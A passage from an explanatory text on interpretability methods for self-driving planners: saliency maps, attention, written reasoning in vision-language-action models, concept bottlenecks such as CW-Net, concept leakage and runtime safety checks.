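Bound propagation uses every weight in a network, so only the developer or an assessor who receives the weights can do it. In road tests, by contrast, anyone can count a car's crashes without access to its software.

But the verifier can work with weights that people cannot interpret, because it does the same arithmetic on them whatever a unit responds to. A network can therefore be a black box and still have a proven limit on its steering. In the van example, engineers could blend an image of a white van with an otherwise identical image of a blue one and try to prove that the car brakes for every mixture of the two, without having to find out why it brakes.

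Such a proof would settle whether the van's colour matters in that blend, but not on the next street.

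## Explanations produced after training

Engineers can apply an explanation method to a trained network to find out what it is responding to. The common methods produce a heat map over the image, a set of attention weights or a sentence. People tend to believe an explanation that points to what they would have looked at themselves, but that is a poor test of whether it reflects what the network actually used.

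### Heat maps and gradients

To make a heat map, a program takes a trained network and one image and colours each pixel by how much it influences the output. The simplest version uses gradients, which are slopes like those used in training. Here, though, the program keeps the weights fixed and calculates how steeply the output f changes with each pixel xᵢ:

hᵢ = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

Take a toy network with two pixels, x₁ on the pedestrian's coat and x₂ on the van. Its output is the braking in metres per second squared:

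f = 3 × ReLU(0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.4)

With x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the car brakes at 2.7. Brightening the coat pixel by 0.01 adds 0.015 to the braking, a slope of 1.5. The same change to the van pixel adds 0.06, a slope of 6. The map therefore shows the van four times as strongly as the pedestrian, which gives an engineer reason to suspect that this network brakes for vans.

However, a slope measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the braking output is capped at 5, and the pedestrian alone is more than enough to reach the cap. Brightening her coat slightly then doesn't change the output, so her pixels have a slope of zero and don't show up on the map, even though erasing her would release the brakes.

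Other methods modify the gradient calculation. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness.

### Maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and drew the maps again. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal, but some maps hardly changed.

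*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results for a photograph of a bird. The plain gradient map changed strongly, but with gradient-times-input the bird's outline stayed visible throughout. One likely reason is that this method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the image shows through whatever the gradients are.

In another check, the researchers trained networks on randomly assigned labels, so the networks had nothing meaningful to learn. Many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for a handwritten zero, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), and only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. An edge map of the street with the van would outline the pedestrian clearly, and a viewer might conclude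 that the car had detected her.

Researchers still use the weight check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a newer type of image classifier. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about which pixels matter. A stricter measure, infidelity, compares the change in output predicted from the map with the measured change when the image is altered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as the average squared difference between the two. If a map attributes 2 metres per second squared of braking to the pedestrian, but erasing her reduces the braking by only 0.5, the squared difference for that test is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25.

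*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies another test, which removes from the training images the pixels that the maps mark as important and then trains a new classifier on the altered images. If the new classifier's accuracy is sharply lower, the maps had found useful pixels.

A map that looks more sensible is not necessarily more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined training methods that use explanations to steer networks away from shortcuts, and found that some of them improved the maps' appearance more consistently than their fidelity. It adds that high fidelity does not show that a network relies on the right evidence. A faithful map may reveal that the network relies on a shortcut, which is useful for an engineer to know.

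### Attention weights

Some networks produce a kind of heat map as they run. An attention layer gives each region of the image a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and multiplies the region's features by that weight before passing them on. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network of this kind to predict steering angles from camera images. On three data sets totaling 16 hours of driving, adding attention did not make the steering predictions worse.

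A high weight shows that a region could have influenced the steering, but later layers may not have used it. Kim and Canny therefore added a step called causal filtering, which *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes in detail. A program picks random points from the attention map, groups them into clusters and draws an outline around each cluster. It then masks one outlined area in the original image and runs the network again. The area stays on the map only if masking it noticeably changes the steering prediction, so a lane marking might stay while a tree's shadow is removed. The remaining areas included various features that human drivers also use.

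The filtering provides better evidence than the weights because it changes the input and measures the result. But a masked patch in the middle of a road looks unnatural, and the network may react to the patch itself. Attention maps can also be too vague to help. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary attention to the ChauffeurNet driving model and found that the maps made the model no easier to interpret.

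Current language-based driving models use attention throughout, so researchers can measure how much of it goes to each kind of input. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a model that writes out its reasoning and then a trajectory. While the model produced the trajectory, 1.8% of its last layer's attention went to the camera images, 19.4% to the written reasoning, and 27.0% to a text listing the car's speed, recent path and route.

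These shares don't prove what determined the trajectory, so Song and colleagues also trained models with some inputs missing. A model with neither images nor written reasoning scored 92.9 out of 100 in an open-loop test, compared with 92.6 for the model that had both. Removing the speed, path and route but keeping the images and reasoning lowered the score to 54.6. Li and colleagues had found the same dependence on the car's own motion in planners that don't use language.

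### Sentences from a second network

Kim and other researchers later generated explanations in words. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) introduced BDD-X, a data set of dashboard videos, each about 40 seconds long, with annotators' descriptions of what the car did and why. An entry might pair "the car slows down" with "because a pedestrian is crossing". Researchers still use the data, and the version in *X-Blocks* (2026) contains 16,392 explanations.

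The 2018 system had two networks, one that controlled the car and one that produced a sentence from the video. The researchers aligned the networks' attention maps so that the sentence would concern parts of the scene that influenced the controller. They called the results "introspective explanations" and compared them with "rationalizations", for which the second network used only the controller's output.

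Alignment helps, but it can't ensure that the sentence is faithful. If the pedestrian and the edge of the van lie in the same region of the image, the controller could react to the van while the sentence names the pedestrian, and the two attention maps would still match. The training sentences also come from people watching the video, not from the drivers, so the second network learns the reasons an observer would give.

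Among later data sets, BDD-OIA focused on complicated scenes and the objects that influence a decision, and BDD-3AA added outlines of those objects. In one human evaluation that Kuznietsov and colleagues review, people found explanations that pointed to objects more persuasive than those that highlighted pixels. Adding text increased their trust, though persuading people helps only if the explanation is right.

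### Writing the reason before the trajectory

Newer vision-language-action models generate both a written reason and a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a prominent example, which takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a short "chain of causation" such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking", and then outputs a trajectory of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

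To create the training sentences, people and automatic labelling programs first find the moment of a driving decision in a video. They choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list, then record only causes that were visible before that moment, so that a label can't explain a decision by something that happened afterwards. After the model learns to imitate these examples, reinforcement learning rewards it for good reasoning and for trajectories that match the reasoning. NVIDIA reports that this second stage improved the match by 37%. It also reports that the model plans up to 12% better on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a trajectory.

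Alpamayo writes a reason before it produces a trajectory, but the trajectory does not have to depend on that reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of the model that produces the trajectory also has access to the images, the car's motion and the prompt. If that part does not use the written reason, the reason is a post-hoc explanation even though it came first.

Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. NVIDIA's 12% result is evidence that the reasoning is functional. When Gammelli and Pavone had people evaluate a driving model's reasoning, better trajectories did not consistently come with better reasoning. Their training method improved faithfulness by 4% over existing methods for matching words and actions, so current training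 can be improved somewhat.

### Whether the words match the trajectory

The easiest thing to test about an explanation is whether it matches the car's planned trajectory. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 explanations and their trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from real drives. They first judged each explanation without looking at the trajectory and found 50 unreliable. Of these, 43 misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory.

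*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) looked only at sentences that stated a move to the left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce. The trajectory of AutoVLA, another driving model, did so in 187 of 202.

The figure may make Alpamayo look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the trajectory ended, but on a bend to the right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was initially pointing. Yu and colleagues give an example in which a correct "nudge left" ended 6.58 metres to the right by this measure. The problem matters most for small movements within a lane and least for turns at junctions.

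Even perfect agreement between a model's explanations and its driving would not show that the explanations are faithful. Suppose a model brakes whenever it detects a parked van and writes "pedestrian" whenever it detects a pedestrian. If every test street has both, the model will brake and write "pedestrian" every time, even though the van caused the braking.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a case of misleading agreement. It compared each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going with its planned action in simulated encounters with pedestrians, stopped cars, traffic lights and stop signs. ORION's planned action matched its stated intention in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation and distance, while the rate for Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13%. ORION's words therefore looked more trustworthy, but this impression did not hold up when the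 researchers changed them.

### Changing the reason

If a trajectory depends on what a sentence means, changing the meaning should change the trajectory. Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that had made ORION brake and inserted it at other moments of a drive on an empty road. The passage shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The reduction was 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense and 0.85 metres when they replaced the passage with the word "depicts" repeated, so the passage's meaning did not explain the effect.

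The meaning of the text affected how far Alpamayo 1.5 planned to drive. On the same empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the planned distance, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it. A simulated car that kept receiving the text about a car ahead had travelled 20 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds.

Manalu and colleagues made similar changes on recordings of real drives. They kept the images the same, edited the model's own sentence and measured how far the trajectory moved. Since any new wording might have some effect, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the remaining movement as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking out the cameras. A negative number means the edit moved the trajectory less than the paraphrase did.

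| Edit to the reason | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless symbols | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text mattered more than its content. AutoVLA's words and direction agreed in 187 of 202 scenes, so it is a second case in which good agreement hid a weak connection. For Alpamayo 1.5, the content mattered more. Deleting its reason had no more effect than rewording it, which suggests that the model can plan from its other inputs, but a wrong reason still pushed the trajectory off course.

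Studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Manalu and colleagues both found that Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory responds to the meaning of its reasoning text, and does so more consistently than in the older Alpamayo-R1. Nguyen and colleagues call the reasoning strongly causal, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe a weak connection, but their results differ less than these descriptions suggest. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated images unlike the model's training data, which probably made it rely less on its cameras, and they treat their measured effects as upper limits. On real recordings, the images seem to influence the trajectory much more than the text does.

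Song and colleagues found even less influence in the model they had trained. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, its open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a similar problem in a robot model, whose next actions hardly changed after researchers corrected its false statement about what it was gripping.

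### Removing the named cause

Editing an explanation shows whether its wording affects the trajectory, but not whether it identifies the right cause. If the planner brakes for a pedestrian, an explanation that mentions the pedestrian could be faithful even if the planner doesn't use it.

To test that, engineers have to change the scene, for example by erasing the pedestrian and her shadow while leaving the van where it is. They should also run the model with another object of similar size erased instead, such as a litter bin, in case the editing itself affects the network. If the braking stops only when the pedestrian is erased, she was a cause of it.

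Manalu and colleagues ran a version of this test on three models. They removed objects with an image-editing program that also removes shadows and reflections, checked the results by hand and discarded scenes in which traces of the object remained. For Alpamayo 1.5, the test covered 157 objects given as reasons in the model's sentences. Once an object was removed, it consistently disappeared from the models' sentences, but the new trajectory did not always match the new sentence. In one scene, the sentence changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left for another vehicle, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

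The test has limits. If there is also a red light, the car should stop with or without the pedestrian, so unchanged braking does not show that the model ignored her. The test also kept the car's recorded speed and recent path. If the car had already begun to slow for the pedestrian, it may continue to slow after she is erased, because those records still reflect her presence. The test also cannot check a reason such as "the road is clear", because it names no object to remove.

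A model also needs to identify which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) counts an object as an active cause if removing it would have changed the car's motion. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because she would matter if she stepped out, and a parked car well out of the way is a distractor. On questions about these distinctions, the best of 13 models scored 70.6%, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at predicting how the car should drive in altered scenes.

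Designers can avoid part of this problem by building the system so that its decisions depend on the explanation. For example, the planner CW-Net uses named concepts to help choose a trajectory.

### Using explanations to find faults

An explanation can be unreliable as evidence of safety and still help engineers find mistakes. In the earlier example of causal confusion, a heat map might highlight the brake light on the dashboard. The engineer doesn't have to trust the map, because she can cover the light and test whether the car still brakes.

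Nguyen and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 when it kept getting stuck on an empty suburban road. The reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the system failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. This showed that the false sentences had helped hold the car back, though using the replacement instruction on a real road would be dangerous.

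Explanations can also suggest what data to collect. In the 150 cases that Yu and colleagues examined, 61 of 75 sentences about keeping to a lane were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes. A team could respond by checking the lane-change labels in its training data and adding more examples.

Changes in the explanation can also reveal when a model's trajectory is unstable. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise or fog to images from 1,996 drives, or changed their brightness. When Alpamayo-R1's explanation changed, its trajectory moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the explanation stayed the same. This link may exist only because bad images disturb both outputs, so it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful. But engineers can use it to choose scenes for further testing without labeling them first.

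Yu and colleagues found unsafe plans by looking for mismatches between words and trajectory. They gave a language model each of the 100 reliable sentences, with the trajectory and its position relative to the lane, and asked whether the two matched. The best version flagged 25 plans, including 7 of the 9 that people had judged unsafe; the other 18 were false alarms. A simpler check of the distance to other road users found 4 of the 9 and raised 33 false alarms. An engineer looking for new test cases could therefore review a quarter of the plans and find most of the dangerous ones, but would miss the two unsafe plans that matched their sentences. The researchers had also set aside the 50 unreliable sentences by hand, and the plans that came with those included another eight unsafe ones.

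## Planners built around human-readable concepts

A concept bottleneck is the usual way to make a network's decision depend on its explanation. The network first scores concepts that people have named, such as "pedestrian entering lane" or "red light", and then computes its decision from those scores alone.

### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as one function inside another:

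ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g turns it into concept scores, and f turns the scores into the output ŷ. For the car approaching the van, x might hold several million brightness values and g(x) only 30 scores. The image affects the braking only through those 30 scores.

An engineer can therefore test a score's effect by editing it. If she sets "pedestrian entering lane" to zero, runs f again and finds that the car no longer brakes, that score caused the braking. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. They stress that it changes the network's estimate, not the world, so it shows how the output depends on that estimate. Erasing the pedestrian from the image, as in the tests of written explanations, is a different experiment because it changes the network's input.

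To train a bottleneck, developers need examples labelled with both the concepts and the correct output. They can train g and f separately, with f learning from the true concept labels. They can also train g first and then train f on g's imperfect scores, or train both together to minimise

output error + λ × concept error

A large λ keeps the scores close to their labels. With a small λ, training can change what a score responds to if this improves the output. If λ is zero, the labels don't affect training, and the system is an ordinary black box with one narrow layer.

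### Readable outputs beside the decision

Many driving networks display named concepts without having a bottleneck. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such network, UniAD. It tracks road users, maps the road, forecasts motion and predicts which patches of ground will soon be occupied, and an engineer can view all of these outputs on a screen.

But UniAD's planner starts from a learned vector that represents the car itself, not from what is on the screen. The tracking and forecasting parts have already updated this vector, and the planner adds a command such as "turn left". It then uses attention to draw information from a bird's-eye-view grid of the street, which UniAD computes from the camera images. Each cell of the grid holds learned numbers with no human-readable labels. If the network has learned to slow down for vans, it can detect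 the van from this grid, whatever the screen shows about pedestrians.

The grid can be enough for planning. Li and colleagues, whose work on the car's own speed is discussed above, also built a simple planner that predicts a trajectory directly from grid features, without perception or prediction modules.

One readable output does affect UniAD's final path. Once the planner has proposed a path τ̂, a separate calculation looks for a path τ that minimises

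λ₁ × |τ − τ̂|² + λ₂ × Σ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

The first term keeps the new path close to the proposal. In the second, Oₜ is the predicted map of occupied ground at time t, and D rises as the car's position τₜ gets closer to an occupied patch. An engineer could delete the patches occupied by the pedestrian from the map and check whether the path moves. Even if the path doesn't move, the pedestrian may still have influenced the original proposal through the grid.

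UniAD combines two arrangements whose problems Koh and colleagues describe in general terms. In the first, a network predicts concepts and an output side by side, so editing a concept leaves the output unchanged. In the second, the output depends on the concepts and also directly on the raw input, so editing a concept has some effect, but no one can isolate what that concept contributed.

### CW-Net, step by step

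The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, adds a bottleneck to a planner that can already drive. It applies to planners that propose several trajectories and pick the best one. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published CW-Net in *Nature* in September 2026.

Suppose the planner has proposed trajectories for keeping its speed, slowing down and stopping. Its network turns each candidate k, together with the scene around the car, into an embedding eₖ, a long list of numbers without labels. In the original planner, a final layer turns the embedding directly into a reward, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward. CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new parts:

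pₖ = g(eₖ)

rₖ = h(pₖ)

The concept classifier g converts the embedding into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The new reward layer h computes the reward rₖ from these probabilities alone. The car then follows the candidate with the largest rₖ, and the screen displays the concepts.

The original network stays frozen, so training sets only the weights of the new parts. The MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the classifier learned from 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. CW-Net should therefore reproduce that planner's recurring mistakes, which is useful if the aim is to find them.

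An invented example shows how the concepts determine the planner's decision. Let a be the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle", b the probability of "close to cyclist" and c the probability of "making slow progress". The reward is −4a − 6b − 2c.

| Candidate | a | b | c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | −3.4 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −2.2 |

The car stops because stopping has the higher reward, −2.2. If an engineer sets a to zero for both candidates, the rewards become −0.6 for keeping speed and −1.8 for stopping, so the car keeps its speed. This shows that the car stopped because of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle".

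This holds only if CW-Net is driving. A company might prefer to leave the original planner in control and run CW-Net beside it to display its concepts. The original planner would then not use the concepts, and they would be a post-hoc explanation of a similar but separate system.

### Three stops on the road

Motional installed CW-Net in a test car with a safety driver at the wheel. Momchil Tomov, an engineer at the company and one of the paper's senior authors, writes that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. MIT News reports that the road tests took place on a private track, while Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, also mentions public roads around Las Vegas.

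In one case, the car stopped near parked cars. The braking alone would fit several explanations a driver could think of, such as a narrow gap or a door that might open.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, although none was there. Tomov calls this a hallucination based on the planner's training data, and reports that the explanation helped the team predict the problem and eventually fix it.

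In the remaining case, the concepts showed that the planner was not taking a cyclist into account. The driver had good reason to think it was handling cyclists well, because the car stopped every time it approached this one. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and the car stopped only because an emergency braking procedure took over at close range. The driver became more careful around the cyclist, and Tomov writes that later analysis confirmed the diagnosis.

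A test that counted only collisions would have recorded the cyclist case as a success. An engineer who learned that the backup had braked could repair the planner before a situation arose that the backup couldn't handle.

These are a few cases from one experimental planner, so we cannot estimate from them how often CW-Net's explanations are right. In the cone and cyclist cases, though, the researchers had evidence besides the display. They removed the cone and saw the car stop anyway, and they checked afterwards which part of the car had braked for the cyclist.

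### The online study

The researchers also ran a larger online simulation study with non-experts, using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the car would do.

An earlier version of the paper reports 120 participants. The study measured how strongly they agreed with a mistaken belief about the car, such as that it was stopping for the cone. The average rating was 3.37 with explanations and 5.46 without them. Many studies of explanations measure trust, which can rise even when the explanation is wrong. This study used a belief that the researchers knew to be false, so less agreement meant a better understanding.

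Participants at home don't have to take the wheel, however. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* repeats several limits from the project's web page, which describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities. The pedestrian at the van is one second from the car's path, so the display probably couldn't help a driver avoid her, though the driver could use it beforehand to learn how the planner tends to behave.

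### What a concept score can carry

Tomov describes CW-Net's explanations as causally faithful because the final decision depends only on the concepts. Kenny told MIT News that this provides "certain guarantees". The design does guarantee that nothing bypasses the concept scores, but not that each score contains only the information its name suggests.

With no cyclist near the car, the "close to cyclist" score might be 0.02 on an empty street and 0.04 beside a parked van. A person would read both as "no cyclist", but the reward layer receives the exact numbers. If its training rewards braking beside vans, it can learn to magnify the difference, and the car would then use the cyclist score to brake for the van.

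Researchers call this concept leakage. CW-Net passes on probabilities, known as soft labels, instead of a plain yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that leakage occurs when a model does this.

The false meaning can have little to do with the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people in photographs as male or female. It stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it choose "male". Leakage like this doesn't lower the model's accuracy, so a developer who checks only performance is unlikely to notice it.

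To measure leakage, researchers use mutual information, written I(A; B). This is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the correct output, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

When a concept's score leaks information, it contains more information about the output than the concept itself does. For example, in a test set with no cyclists, the true value of "close to cyclist" is always "no", so it provides 0 bits about braking. If half the scenes contain a van and only those scenes require braking, a score that is always 0.04 beside a van and 0.02 elsewhere identifies every scene that requires braking. The score therefore provides 1 bit about braking, all of it from leakage.

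Information can also leak between concepts. For example, the score for "red light" might reveal whether there is a cyclist. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes separate scores for this kind of leakage and for leakage about the output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four concept-based designs, though not for driving. Three of the designs had average scores between 0.05 and 0.11 for leakage about the output. The fourth scored only 0.002, because it predicted the output from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the decision passes through the concepts, as it does in CW-Net.

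A low "close to cyclist" score does not by itself prove that a planner ignores cyclists, because information about the cyclist might leak into another concept's score and reach the reward layer that way. This is why the later analysis of what had stopped the car was important.

Designers can reduce leakage by rounding every score to yes or no, but this usually makes the output less accurate. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that models with yes-or-no concepts leak little and become accurate once a user corrects many of their concepts. Without corrections, they are far less accurate than the paper's own models, which keep soft scores but are penalized in training for carrying surplus information.

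Rounding also discards information that belongs to the concept. A 0.4 probability that a pedestrian is entering the lane is a good reason to slow down, but rounding turns it into "no". Worse driving by CW-Net with rounded scores would therefore not by itself prove leakage. In a more specific test, the *Foundation Models* paper trains one simple classifier on the true values of concepts that have little to do with the output, and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the output much better, they contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

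### Why a concept fires

Even without leakage, the classifier can be wrong about what is happening on the street. An earlier version of the CW-Net paper reports 23% precision for concept classification, so fewer than one in four of the concepts the classifier detected were actually present.

This may be less bad than it sounds, because precision is often low for rare things. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenes contain a stopped vehicle ahead, and a classifier finds 90 of them but raises a false alarm in 3% of the other 9,900 scenes, or 297 times. Its precision is 90 out of 387, or 23%, even though it classifies about 97% of all scenes correctly. Still, a safety driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen needs to know that there may well be no stopped vehicle ahead.

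An explanation can be faithful even when it includes a wrong concept. The planner stopped the car beside the cone because of its score for a stopped vehicle, so the display showed the correct cause even though there was no vehicle. Someone can use that explanation to predict what the car will do next, but not to learn what is on the road.

The display also doesn't show what caused the phantom vehicle. A frozen neural network turned data about the scene into an embedding of unlabelled numbers, and the classifier computed the score from that embedding. The trigger might have been the shape of the kerb, a shadow or an odd pattern in the laser measurements. To find it, engineers would have to use the methods from the previous sections, such as changing the scene one item at a time. CW-Net narrows the search to whatever raised one score, but the part of the network they have to search is still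 a black box.

A planner's concepts also explain only the planner's own decisions. The cyclist would have seen the car stop, but a backup system outside CW-Net caused the stop.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

If interpretable systems drove as well as black boxes, developers would have little reason to build black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability always comes at the expense of accuracy. She criticises a well-known DARPA graph that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units.

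One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained far more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Interpretability improved accuracy there, and it could do the same for a driving team that finds a phantom vehicle in its planner.

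Rudin makes this argument most strongly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with a column for age. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

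The case against her is strongest for raw sensor data. No single pixel means anything, so somebody has to choose the concepts, and any list will leave something out. If the list has no entry for feet, for example, a strict bottleneck discards the pedestrian's feet under the van. Developers can add the entry once they have thought of it, whereas a black box might learn to use the feet without anyone thinking of them.

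The results from Koh and colleagues are consistent with both sides of the argument. They trained networks to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. In their results, lower numbers are better.

| Design | X-ray error (grades) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
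| Bottleneck, one part after the other | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the strictest versions made about 40% more mistakes than the ordinary network. Training both parts together removed most of these extra mistakes, but this is also the method that lets the network adjust its concepts to suit the output, so some of the improvement may come from leakage.

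Driving seems more like the bird example than the x-ray one, because there is no agreed list of ten things that determine how to drive. Yet Tomov reports that CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1% in benchmarks. Either its concepts contain nearly everything the planner needs, or their exact probabilities carry the remaining information. Driving scores can't show which is true, though the answer matters a great deal for the explanations.

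### Readable planners on driving benchmarks

Simulators allow a more direct comparison because researchers can swap one planner for another and keep everything else the same. nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark, gives planners the true positions of all objects and a detailed map. This is the kind of structured data Rudin has in mind, and the differences between planners on nuPlan are small. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compiles scores out of 100 for a standard set of scenarios. With traffic that reacts to the car, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scores 92.1, and two learned planners score 90.6 and 82.8. The weaker learned planner gets the highest score, 92.9, when rules refine its output.

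A real car has to work from its own noisy perception. Look therefore froze UniAD and replaced only its planner. He built 16 replacements from textbook methods. Each first picks a path and then chooses a trajectory, checking it against UniAD's forecasts of other vehicles. Twelve search for a path around stationary obstacles, while the other four use the course of the road as their path and avoid obstacles only when choosing the trajectory. The planners receive UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines but not its unlabelled grid, so a person can read every quantity they use.

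He tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates camera images from recordings of real drives and inserts additional cars. Its score, also out of 100, combines progress along the route with collisions, comfort and staying on the road. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the 16 textbook planners did better, and the best reached 41.8. The gain depended on what the other cars were doing:

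| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Steering towards the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

This is good evidence that UniAD's unreadable features did not give its planner an advantage in these scenarios, as they should have if the extra information matters as much as advocates of end-to-end training suppose. But UniAD dates from 2023, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD's developers had validated it only in open-loop tests. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, slightly higher than the best textbook planner. HUGSIM also contains no added pedestrians or cyclists and does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which may inflate the score of a planner that swerves around parked cars.

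The replacement also helped locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In 131 others, both planners hit a car. Those crashes might come from a missed detection, a wrong forecast or poor planning, and Look could not distinguish these causes without rerunning the planners on the simulator's true object positions.

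## Independent checks around a learned planner

Engineers can also keep a learned planner they cannot interpret and test each trajectory it proposes before the car follows it. A runtime check accepts or rejects each trajectory, and a fallback takes over when the check rejects one.

Suppose the planner fails to respond to the pedestrian who has stepped out from behind the van and keeps proposing trajectories that continue at 9 metres per second. The runtime check uses the hand-written braking rule from earlier, under which the car needs 12.8 metres to stop, including a 2-metre margin. Ten times a second, it calculates how far the car would be from her after another tenth of a second on the proposed trajectory. When the car is 18 metres away, the check accepts the trajectory. At 13.5 metres, driving on would bring the car to 12.6 metres, so the check rejects the trajectory and the fallback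 brakes, stopping the car 2.7 metres short of her.

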